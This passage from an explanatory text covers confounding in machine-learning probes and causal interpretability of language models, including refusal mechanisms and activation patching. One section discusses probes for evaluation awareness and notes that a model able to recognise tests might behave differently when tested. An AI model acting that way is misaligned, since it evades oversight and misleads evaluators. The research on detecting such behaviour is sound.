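They also tried to diagnose attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from recordings of 126 people's speech. The AUC was 0.71 at first, 0.86 after they regressed out age, sex, education and depression score, and 0.91 after they regressed out the depression score alone. To check whether this had uncovered a hidden signal, they shuffled the speech features among the participants, which destroyed any link with ADHD. They then regressed out the depression score again, and the AUC was still 0.84. Most of the apparent accuracy therefore came from depression, which was strongly correlated with ADHD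 in this sample. Clinicians using this model might diagnose ADHD in people who are depressed.

Features that are skewed or have few possible values are especially prone to leakage, and the risk grows with the number of features. Hamdan and colleagues distinguish leakage from collider bias because it can occur even when the variable is a true common cause, so drawing the right causal diagram does not prevent it. They recommend checking whether accuracy rises after removal and, if it does, repeating the analysis with shuffled features. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) reports slightly better predictions after sex, age and education were removed and attributes this to leakage, though a small difference is weaker evidence than a shuffling test.

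### Stable prediction without a causal diagram

The statistical usage is well justified when the aim is only to make predictions that hold up elsewhere. A hospital buying a pneumonia detector wants it to work on its own patients. If the scanner's association with pneumonia is likely to differ there from the training data, it matters little whether the scanner is a common cause or a mediator. Researchers don't need a causal diagram to test whether predictions hold up when the association changes. Müller and Berens did so by reversing the association in the test images.

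Analysts still need some knowledge of what produces an association to judge whether it is likely to change. The association between asthma and survival would probably have held at another hospital with similar treatment habits, so a search for unstable associations could have missed it. But it would have changed once doctors began using the model's predictions to decide whom to admit.

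## Concept probes in language models: reading one thing through another

A hospital may need only stable predictions from a pneumonia detector, but researchers train small classifiers on the internals of a language model to find out what the model represents. A classifier that predicts a concept by detecting something else will mislead them, even if all its predictions are right.

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, its *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The usual kind is linear and computes a score w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries. To build a probe for negative opinions, for example,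 researchers run labelled reviews through the model and fit w and b to the labels without changing the model. If the probe then classifies new reviews correctly, they usually conclude that the model represents whether an opinion is negative, and they treat w as the direction that represents it.

### A probe for tests that detects their layout

Researchers want to know whether language models can tell a test from ordinary use, because a model that can might behave differently when tested. Several groups have trained probes that separate benchmark questions from user prompts with high accuracy. But benchmark questions also look different, for example in having four lettered options after the question.

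*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's purpose from its layout. The usual training set had 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 user prompts of similar length. Devbunova added user prompts that another language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue test to stand in for test items in conversational form. The probes used activations from Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. The table shows the share of each group that the probes classified as a test.

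| Training texts | Benchmark questions | Conversational test items | User prompts | User prompts in benchmark layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user prompts | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe detects the layout. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect on it.

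The probe trained on all four groups does much better, but it may also rely on a shortcut, distinguishing the sources by their subject matter. Both groups of user prompts come from one collection of conversations, both groups of test items come from published tests, and Devbunova tested the probe on held-out items from the same sources.

### The dataset as a common cause

Let T be the concept, here whether a prompt is a test, and N the *nuisance variable*, a property such as layout that varies together with the concept but is not the concept. The causal diagram has three parts:

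- concept ← data collection → nuisance
- concept → text → activations → score
- nuisance → text

When researchers take tests from benchmarks and user prompts from chat logs, the source determines both a prompt's purpose and its layout. Data collection is therefore a common cause of the two, and both affect the activations through the text. This creates a back-door path from purpose (the concept) through data collection to layout (the nuisance), then through the text to the activations. A probe trained on these data is confounded in the structural sense.

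A simplified model shows how much this matters. Suppose the activations are

h = T·u + N·v + noise

where T and N are 0 or 1, and u and v are the directions, each of length 1, in which the activations move when a text gains the concept or the nuisance. One common probe, the *difference in means*, takes the average activations of texts with the concept and subtracts the average of texts without it. The result is

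w = u + r·v, with r = P(N = 1 | T = 1) − P(N = 1 | T = 0)

This is the omitted-variable formula from the renewal example, with directions in place of numbers. The effect of the concept on the activations is u, and r·v is the bias. Changing only the nuisance in a text moves the score by w·v, and changing only the concept moves it by w·u. The ratio of the two is

(c + r)/(1 + c·r)

where c = u·v is the *cosine similarity* of the two directions, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

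Suppose 90 percent of the texts with the concept have the nuisance, and 10 percent of the others do, so r = 0.8. If the concept and nuisance directions are perpendicular, the nuisance has 80 percent as much influence on the probe's score as the concept. Balancing the training texts makes r zero, so the probe direction w equals the concept direction u. But if the overlap c between the concept and nuisance directions is 0.5, the nuisance still has half the concept's influence. Removing the confounding correctly shows how the concept changes the activations, but a probe built from that result can still respond to the nuisance because the model represents the two in overlapping directions.

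The association between concept and nuisance can come from a common cause or from the way researchers select texts. In the causal diagram in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022), the common cause is the meaning a writer wants to convey, which determines both the choice of words and their grammatical features. Researchers can also create the association by sampling texts until concept and nuisance agree in nine cases out of ten. This is selection on a common effect, not confounding in the structural sense. The choice of chest X-rays that tied patients' sex to fluid around the lungs was the same kind of selection. The bias in w is the same either way, because the formula contains only r. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) set such correlations deliberately, for example between past tense and passive voice. Probes recovered the known concepts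 better than other interpretability methods, but the probes' performance dropped sharply at a correlation of 0.9.

### Probes trained on another probe's mistakes

An experiment with photographs shows how accurate a probe can be when trained without any examples of its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, used ResNet50, an image classifier, and 148 kinds of object such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each kind, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without. They then ran this probe on more images without the object until it had misclassified 50 of them as containing it. Finally, they trained a second probe to separate these 50 mistakes from other images without the object, so the second probe for horses was trained without any pictures of horses.

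On balanced test images, where guessing gives 50 percent, the ordinary probes averaged 81 percent accuracy and the probes trained on mistakes averaged 74 percent. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for sinks and toilets, which often occur in the same rooms. Part of this similarity follows from the design, because the ordinary probe was used to select the images on which the other was trained. The 74 percent accuracy is better evidence, though some of it may come from objects that look alike, since a cow that the horse probe mistakes for a horse has a similar outline as well as a similar pasture.

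Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested the role of the surroundings directly by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones. Ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.55, though some of the drop may have occurred because the network has trouble with pasted images. Probes trained to match the object's outline lost much less accuracy, falling from 0.63 to 0.59, but no probe identified the objects well on the altered images.

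### Editing one property of a text

Researchers can change one property of a sentence, N, and leave the rest unchanged. This edit is an intervention on the input, do(N), and the change in the probe's score is the effect of N on that score.

Amini and colleagues did this for Spanish grammatical gender. Their program turns *el programador talentoso* (the talented programmer) into *la programadora talentosa*, changing the noun and every word that agrees with it. In ordinary Spanish, other words in a sentence often indicate the noun's gender. For example, the subject of a sentence about giving birth is usually feminine. Changing *la mujer* (the woman) to *el hombre* (the man) in such a sentence breaks that link and leaves the sentence odd but grammatical. Probes that predicted gender from a representation of the whole sentence were more than 90 percent accurate on the original sentences, but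 only about 60 percent accurate once the data also included the edited ones.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) reports the largest test of this kind so far. It first argues that accuracy cannot detect the problem, using two scores, T and T + 0.5N, where T is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for texts without it, and N is 1 or 0 depending on another property. Both scores rank every text with the concept (1 or 1.5 on the second score) above every text without it (0 or 0.5), so both have a perfect AUC, but only the second changes when N changes.

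Klein tested four pairs of concept and nuisance in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with 70 probes for each pair and model. The probes differed in the layer they read and in the fitting method. Concept and nuisance agreed in 90 percent of the training texts. People had written the edits to the restaurant reviews for an earlier dataset, and a language model wrote the rest, with instructions to change only the nuisance. Klein kept the edits that two language models both judged acceptable. The *shift* is the average change in score after an edit, divided by the gap between the average scores of texts with and without the concept. A shift of 1 means that editing the nuisance moves the score as far as changing the concept would. The table gives the range of shifts among probes whose AUC was statistically equivalent to the best.

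| Texts | Concept | Nuisance | Edits kept | Best AUC (Qwen, Gemma) | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 86 of 210 | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,451 of 1,561 | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 834 of 1,427 | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
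| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | 736 of 1,083 | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

With some of the best probes for Qwen, rewriting only the sentence about the food moved the "service" score more than four fifths of the way to the opposite verdict. Any edit disturbs the activations a little, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms. Their median shift was between 0.01 and 0.06, though the comparison is less fair for the restaurant reviews, where the placebo edits were smaller than the human rewrites. A probe's AUC did not reliably predict its shift; the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across settings.

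Klein edited two nuisances in the Amazon reviews, negation and first-person writing. Negation naturally occurs more often in negative reviews (64 percent) than in positive ones (30 percent), while first-person writing is about equally common in both (66 and 68 percent). When the training data associated each of them equally strongly with negative opinions, probes relied on first-person writing at least as much as on negation. So the probes' reliance on a nuisance depended on its association with the label in their own training set. When Klein balanced the training texts, the average shift nearly vanished for the biographies and the Amazon reviews, but some remained for the restaurant reviews, up to 0.28 for Qwen. In the restaurant reviews, the directions for food and service had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, and this overlap roughly predicted how strongly difference-in-means probes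 responded to the food.

Klein also found a safeguard that takes less work than editing. An analyst can choose the probe that does best on texts where concept and nuisance disagree, such as biographies of female surgeons and male nurses, rather than the probe with the best overall AUC. When the candidates included probes whose fitting procedure first removes the nuisance direction, this choice lowered the shift for Qwen from 0.22 to 0.03 on the biographies and from 0.69 to 0.34 on the restaurant reviews, and reduced AUC by less than 0.01. The analyst needs labels for the nuisance and also has to check ordinary accuracy, since a score that simply reversed the nuisance would look perfect on these texts.

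The edits are the weak point of the study. The two judges often disagreed, and two further language models reread a sample of the accepted negation edits and rated 12 to 22 percent as broken text or as having changed the opinion or some fact. The ranking of probes hardly changed under stricter or looser filters, so the main comparison is more reliable than the exact shifts. Each test also covers only one nuisance, which someone had to identify first.

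### Pairing texts within a topic

Another option is to keep the association out of the training data. In *CG-Probes*, Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) wanted to flag risky questions from cancer patients, using Czech queries from a cancer centre's website. They built difference-in-means probes on the output of embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. Oncologists helped define scales from 0 to 2 for medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity.

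A probe could predict the grade from a query's topic, because queries about liver metastases differ from queries about parking on every scale. Řeháček and colleagues therefore paired each harmless query with a high-risk one on the same topic and averaged the differences. The topic component is the same in both queries, so the subtraction removes it and r is zero for topic. For queries without an exact partner, including 21 percent of the most medically urgent ones, they subtracted the average of the harmless queries in the same topic group.

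They also split the data by topic, so that all queries on one topic went either to training or to testing. A probe that has only learned which topics are urgent gains nothing from that on new topics. The split exposes a nuisance variable that differs between topics, but not one that accompanies urgency in every topic. Artificial style may be such a variable, because real emergencies are so rare in search logs that a language model wrote the high-risk half of the training pairs for both urgency scales. Řeháček and colleagues told the model to keep the length and tone of the original query, and they tested the probes on real queries.

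On 90 real queries, the best probe's agreement with the oncologists was 0.65 for medical urgency and 0.81 for psychological urgency, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The oncologists agreed with each other at 0.78 and 0.96. The probe's figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of 13 configurations on the same queries. Topic explained 12 percent of the variance in the scores for medical urgency and 22 percent for psychological urgency. This dependence on topic need not be an error, since some topics do produce more emergencies.

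The method failed for topic sensitivity. There were no pairs on the same topic, and for most of the sensitive queries the researchers could subtract only the average of all low-grade queries, which were mostly administrative. Topic explained 81 percent of the variance, and agreement with the oncologists was 0.49.

### Subtracting what the surface predicts

When no pairs exist, researchers may try to measure how well surface features predict the label and subtract that from the probe's accuracy. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, examined this approach for benchmark contamination, where test questions may have been in a model's training data. A probe that separates questions that were in the training data from those that weren't would be a useful detector. But in one widely used dataset, the two groups differ in date, and a classifier that used only the texts, with no access to the model,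 reached an accuracy of 0.86.

Plain subtraction was unreliable. Braun simulated activations without any contamination and counted how often the excess accuracy still looked significant. The rate was 0.03 with 96 surface features and 0.99 with 1,200. A classifier with more features needs more data to find the right direction, so at a fixed sample size its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.57, and the gap between it and the probe grew. Adding more controls as a precaution therefore made false findings of contamination more likely.

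Braun's replacement compares the probe's accuracy at different layers, with weights that sum to zero, so the accuracy of the surface classifier cancels out. It also subtracts a placebo baseline, which is the same comparison between two groups of questions that differ on the surface but are both new to the model. In simulations this kept the false alarm rate at 3 to 8 percent. On a real model that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with a random half of a benchmark, one of four tests gave p = 0.0075. But the placebo baseline varied more across random splits than the test statistic did under the null hypothesis. Allowing for this raised p to 0.07, so Braun reported no detection.

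A positive excess would show that the activations contain something beyond the surface features on the analyst's list, but it would be weak evidence about what a given probe reads. If the concept and the nuisance agree in 90 percent of texts, the nuisance alone predicts the concept with 90 percent accuracy, so even a probe that reads the concept perfectly and ignores the nuisance has an excess of only 10 points.

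### What the probe can learn by itself

Researchers also use "confounds" for a different problem with probes. Braun, summarising earlier work, writes that accuracy "confounds what the representation encodes with what the probe can learn". A flexible enough probe with enough training data can compute almost any property from the activations, whether or not the model itself computed it. Accuracy alone then can't separate the two contributions, just as an engineer's four-run experiment can't separate the effect of a third factor from the interaction between the first two. No common cause links the contributions, and balancing the texts would not help.

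In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed this problem with a second measurement. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. A probe can succeed at this *control task* only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its part-of-speech accuracy minus its control-task accuracy.

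| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The neural network's score on parts of speech is thus weak evidence about ELMo, because the network could do nearly as well on arbitrary tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as on the probe. Its own probe scored 74 percent on random tags, but much less when the underlying model had random weights.

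Control tasks remain a standard check. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. That conclusion is too strong when there is a nuisance variable, because a simple linear probe that reads layout instead of purpose would fail on random tags and so appear highly selective. Řeháček and colleagues ran a related check by shuffling the grades among their queries. The topic sensitivity probe's score fell to chance, as it should, even though the probe was mostly measuring topic.

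### Nuisance or part of the concept?

Topic has counted as a nuisance so far, but it isn't one for topic sensitivity, because under the oncologists' guidelines graders rate the subject matter and ignore the tone. "Will I lose my leg?" gets the top grade however calmly the patient asks.

Suppose a dataset has 50 queries with a high grade, 45 of them about prognosis, and 50 with a low grade, 5 of them about prognosis. A probe that detects the topic has found a shortcut if the grade stands for psychological urgency, but it captures much of the intended concept if the grade stands for topic sensitivity. The table of topics against grades is the same in both cases, so no correlation computed from it can distinguish them, just as no statistic computed from Simpson's table could distinguish a common cause from a mediator.

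A property is a component of a concept, rather than a nuisance, if changing it and nothing else in the text would change the correct label. Changing a query's topic from parking to prognosis changes its sensitivity by definition, but does not make the patient suicidal. In causal terms, only a component has an arrow into the label. Whether a property is a component depends on how the concept is defined, so for a vague concept there may be no agreed answer.

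In unclear cases, it is hard to make an edit that changes only the nuisance. Klein's negation edits moved the scores by 0.07 to 0.09 in absolute terms even after balanced training, compared with 0.03 for placebos, probably because replacing "not good" with "bad" makes the opinion harsher and so changes the concept too. In another dataset, of toxic comments that mention Muslims or LGBTQ people, Klein swapped the group for a different one. Both judges accepted only 13 percent of these swaps in one version of the test and 29 percent in the other, mostly because naming another group changed the comment's claim. Grammar can also make an edit impossible. The Spanish word for bridge is always masculine, for example, so Amini and colleagues had to leave such nouns out.

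*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a concept from a nuisance by the model's output instead of the label. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb should agree with "keys", not "cabinet", so the number of "cabinet" is a nuisance. For grammar, the output and the label give the same distinction, because the rules of English determine both the label and the correct next word.

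For Devbunova's prompts, whether a prompt is a test can differ from whether the model treats it as one. Layout is a nuisance variable if the question is whether the prompt is a test. But the model might use layout to decide how to behave, and then a probe that reads layout would correctly identify how the model treats a prompt even when it is wrong about whether the prompt is a test. Editing the prompts can't show whether the model uses layout, because it shows only which properties of the input change the probe's score. Researchers would have to change the activations and observe what the model does.

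## Refusal in a language model: from decoding to intervention

A probe trained on the activations at one layer of a language model may accurately predict which requests the model refuses, but its accuracy does not show that the layer helps to produce the refusals. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use this case to explain what different kinds of evidence show about a model's internals. An earlier layer may carry another concept that influences both the activations and the refusals, so that the concept is a common cause inside the network.

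Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Half of all requests mention a weapon, and the model refuses 80 percent of these and 10 percent of the others. One neuron (a single entry in the layer's list of activations) is active for 90 percent of the requests that mention a weapon and 10 percent of the others, but no later layer uses it. The model then refuses 73 percent of requests when the neuron is active and 17 percent when it is not. If researchers switched the neuron on or off for every request, the refusal rate would be 45 percent either way. The neuron is like the yellow fingers, and the mention of a weapon is like smoking.

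Confounding of this kind can arise only if the probe reads part of a layer. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so earlier layers can affect the refusal only through the full set of activations at the probed layer, across all tokens. Treating that full set as one variable would rule out this confounding, but it would not help researchers find out how the model refuses, because the set contains everything the rest of the network needs. They want to know which neuron, direction or token matters, and one part of a layer can be associated with refusal merely because an earlier concept affects both that part and another part that causes the refusal.

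### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models by three levels that Pearl distinguishes. Let H be the activations under study and Y the refusal.

| Level | Evidence needed | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations and refusals from ordinary runs | Refusal is decodable from H | The model represents refusal in H, or H computes it |
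| Intervention | Runs in which researchers set H | Setting H changes the refusal rate under the tested conditions | H is the only mechanism of refusal, or the effect extends to new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual | The record of one run, and a structural model of what stays fixed | A given change to H would have produced a refusal in that run | The same change would work for other prompts |

The first level compares P(Y | H) with P(Y), and the second compares P(Y | do(H = h)) with P(Y). To intervene, researchers pause the model partway through a run, overwrite some activations and let the later layers continue. In *activation patching*, the new values come from a run on another prompt. In *steering*, researchers add a multiple of some direction to the existing activations.

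The third level concerns a run that has already happened. Pearl's procedure is to infer the background factors behind that run, make the change, and recompute the outcome with the same factors. *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) sets out the formal hierarchy, in which each level contains information that cannot be expressed at the levels below it.

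For a language model, the background factors include the random numbers it uses to choose words. Suppose setting H raises the refusal rate for one prompt from 30 to 60 percent, and the model complied in one unmodified run. The probability that it would have refused had H been set is 0.60 if the two runs use unrelated random numbers.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) proposes keeping the random numbers the same. It treats sampling as adding a random number to each candidate word's log probability and choosing the highest total. If only the text was saved, the method infers random numbers that could have produced it. Suppose the only options are to refuse or comply, and the change raises refusals from 30 to 60 per 100 runs. Under this method, every run that refused before the change still refuses after it. The extra 30 refusals must therefore come from the 70 runs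 that complied, so the probability that a complying run would have refused after the change is 30/70 = 0.43. Other assumptions about the randomness fit the same two rates and give probabilities as high as 0.86. An intervention study measures only those rates, so it cannot determine this probability.

### What common methods establish

Researchers often describe their results at a higher level than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with three common methods. A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Automatic descriptions* are labels that a language model writes for these features. A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components that researchers identify as carrying out a task.

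| Method | Desired conclusion | What the evidence shows | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The features correspond to a unique set of concepts | The features reconstruct the training activations, with few active at a time | Association |
| Automatic description | The feature corresponds to the concept in its label | The label predicts when the feature is active in new text | Association |
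| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Removing the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts | Intervention |

Joshi and colleagues place all three conclusions at the counterfactual level. A label such as "weapons" could describe the invented neuron accurately even though the neuron has no effect on refusals. They also cite a finding that automatic descriptions can score well on randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing.

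To see how common such gaps are, Joshi and colleagues had a language model code 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5 percent (interval about 44 to 63 percent) had wording that could be read as a stronger causal claim than the method supported. This share depends on the coding rules, which put "encodes" and "represents" at the counterfactual level, although an author who writes "encodes" may mean only "is decodable from". When they reclassified the claims that rested only on conventional verbs or on phrases like "the circuit", the share fell to 47 percent. Seven language models agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was (0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement). The result concerns the wording of the claims, not whether the findings are true.

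### Why a network differs from a patient

A doctor never sees both potential outcomes for one patient, but researchers can run a model on the same request twice and change some activations the second time. If they use the same random numbers both times, they observe both outcomes for that request and need no comparison group. They can also record every activation, so the network has no unmeasured part like Fisher's suspected genotype. Overwriting a neuron is the operation that *do* describes. In the weapon example, switching the neuron on and off would show that it has no effect.

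Intervention thus removes the confounding of some activations by earlier ones. It also lets us answer some counterfactual questions. Joshi and colleagues say that ordinary activation patching lacks the structural model that such questions require. This objection seems too strict for claims about activations, because the network's program specifies how each activation depends on the others, but it is fair for claims about concepts.

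Setting a neuron's activation to 3 is a well-defined change, but "setting harmfulness to high" is well defined only once someone specifies which activations represent harmfulness. Total cholesterol was similarly ill-defined as a cause.

Joshi and colleagues discuss this problem in terms of *identifiability*. A quantity is identifiable if the evidence and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. What researchers can identify depends on the changes they can observe or make. If sentiment and topic always change together in a set of texts, a method that learns from those changes recovers a mixture of the two. Researchers might then label the resulting direction "sentiment" or "topic", and intervening on it would not settle which label is right.

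### One change, several concepts

Even when researchers have a feature for each concept, changing one feature may affect several concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* tests this with sentences from an artificial grammar, each labelled for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The researchers trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. The features looked well separated when judged by correlations. Most were informative about only one concept, although each concept was generally spread over about ten features.

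For each concept, the researchers then set the feature most correlated with it to five times that feature's highest value in the training data. Probes at the model's final layer measured how much each concept changed. *Selectivity* is the change in the target concept divided by the sum of the changes in the others. A selectivity of 1 would mean that the combined side effects were as large as the intended effect.

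Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models, types of autoencoder and training conditions. The four concepts have eleven possible values in total, such as past tense or positive sentiment, so each sum covers seven to nine side effects. A typical side effect is about half as large as the intended effect at a selectivity of 0.25, and about a seventh as large at 0.84.

Each feature moves several concepts by itself, and interactions between features do not explain these results. When the researchers steered two features at once, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every test. The side effects also looked similar whether the concepts were weakly or strongly correlated in the autoencoders' training data.

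The study used simple sentences and small models, and some of the apparent side effects may be measurement errors. The researchers checked that probes for one concept were no better than chance on the others, but that may not hold once setting a feature to five times its maximum has distorted the activations. Still, a similar problem could arise with refusal. A direction that raises the refusal rate might change how the model represents the request or make all its answers more cautious, and the refusal rate alone would not distinguish the two.

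### Activations that never occur naturally

Changing activations can also put a model into a state that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even when every value in the altered state is normal by itself. Suppose natural activations have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius r. One run gives (r, 0) and another gives (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first run with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it lies r√2 from the centre.

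Grant and colleagues found such departures in three popular types of intervention. A departure v is harmless to a later layer with weights W if Wv = 0, because the layer then computes the same result. But a departure can also activate a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs. The intervention may then produce the expected answer through this pathway, and researchers would mistakenly conclude that they had found the model's usual mechanism.

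To study this, Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but Liu and Chen could tell which interventions relied on them. One task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". On this task, they used a method that searches for the direction whose replacement best produces the expected answer. When the pathways caused unusual activity in individual neurons, 81 to 100 percent of the method's successes came mainly through the pathways.

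On the pronoun task, two common measures of how far altered activations are from natural ones did worse than guessing at detecting such cases, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46. Liu and Chen's test forces later neurons back into their natural range and measures how much of the model's decision disappears. Its AUC was 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that were visible in individual neurons. When every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

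It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in individual neurons. In one grammar task with Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did, but the researchers had deliberately kept the search away from the direction that normally carries the answer. The problem seems uncommon in ordinary experiments, though the test would miss unusual combinations of activity across neurons.

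Some researchers check that their interventions keep activations within the natural range. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that altered activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals. Patching one token position recovered 24.3 percent of the model's stated confidence, while patching the next position recovered none (−1.4 percent), although both patches moved the activations about equally far from the originals. This comparison is good evidence that the effect was not general disruption, but weaker evidence against a hidden pathway, since Liu and Chen found that activations close to natural ones can still trigger one.

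### Several explanations for one result

Even if an intervention is selective and natural, more than one explanation may fit its results. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. A single algorithm could also match different parts of a network.

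Redundancy is one reason. A model might give a certain answer if either of two components is active, and normally both are. Each component then looks like the mechanism in a patching experiment, because activating it produces the answer, but looks irrelevant in a removal experiment, because the other component still produces it. Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse testing both whether a component is sufficient and whether it is necessary, though neither test rules out that another component could also produce the answer.

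Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Let r be the encoder, which turns activations x into features, and q the decoder, which turns them back. The reconstruction error is ‖x − q(r(x))‖². For any invertible function a, the encoder a⁻¹ ∘ r and the decoder q ∘ a have the same error, but their features can be mixtures of the original ones. Requiring that few features be active rules out many such mixtures, but several solutions can still do about equally well. In another of these solutions, a feature labelled "refusal" might be split in two or merged with something else.

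Researchers can narrow the possibilities with more varied data or further assumptions. Joshi and colleagues add that different tasks need different amounts of certainty. Steering may require only the right group of directions, while editing individual facts requires the right individual features. A classifier needs even less, because any invertible linear transformation of the activations preserves the information it uses.

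### Predicting behaviour without a causal account

Some researchers think interpretability does not always need a causal explanation. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets. The positive examples were correctly nested, and the negative ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could succeed either by counting brackets or by checking their nesting. All the models classified at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly. To find out which rule each had learned, Li and colleagues tested the models on strings with equal numbers of brackets in the wrong order, such as "())(".

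To see whether the models' behaviour on familiar strings alone could have predicted the results, Li and colleagues looked at *attention heads*, the components that determine how much weight a model gives to each token. Some heads distinguished positions where more brackets had closed than opened from all other positions. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. However, only 68 percent of the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head.

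The researchers then replaced the attention patterns with uniform ones to see whether the heads caused this behaviour. Models with one type of head became less likely to follow the nesting rule, but models with another type became more likely to follow it. The second type was as strongly associated with following the rule as the first, yet it suppressed that behaviour. Replacing the patterns with their averages or changing one head at a time gave the same result, so the finding does not depend on one unnatural intervention.

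The training settings are a likely common cause, because the number of layers and the penalty on large weights influenced which rule a model learned. These settings predicted the rule better than the heads did when the test models shared settings with the training models (AUC 0.95 against 0.85). When Li and colleagues tested the predictors on combinations of settings absent from the training set, the settings did little better than chance (0.54), but the heads reached 0.73. The heads therefore contain information that the settings do not, and the prediction is useful even though it is associational.

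However, it would be a poor guide to changing a model. A developer who strengthened the second type of head to encourage nesting would probably get less nesting. The causal test had limits too. Making attention uniform reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Researchers who intervened only on familiar strings might have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

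A second experiment used 79 models that turn English statements into questions. Whether a model had a head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary verb predicted which grammatical rule it would apply to new sentences (AUC 0.76). Changing these heads altered accuracy on those sentences by less than one percentage point, so the reversal in the bracket task may be unusual. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach relied on hundreds of models and a known set of rules. Someone studying a single large model has no similar group of models to compare it with.

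*Pragmatic interpretability*, one of six orientations in the field according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, is a broader defence of judging methods by their results. According to Joshi and colleagues, its proponents, including Neel Nanda, recommend choosing measurable tasks that stand in for a practical goal and judging methods by their success on them. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would solve the task but fail at the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed.

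The reply is persuasive when conditions will change in ways nobody can test beforehand, but less so when researchers can test a method under the conditions in which they will use it. A company could use the invented neuron to forecast how many requests its model will refuse next month, provided that users keep asking for similar things. But suppose the company retrains the model to answer legitimate questions about weapons, such as historians' questions, and the refusal rate for requests that mention a weapon falls from 80 to 20 percent. The refusal rate among requests that activate the neuron would fall from 73 to 19 percent, while the neuron would be active as often as before.
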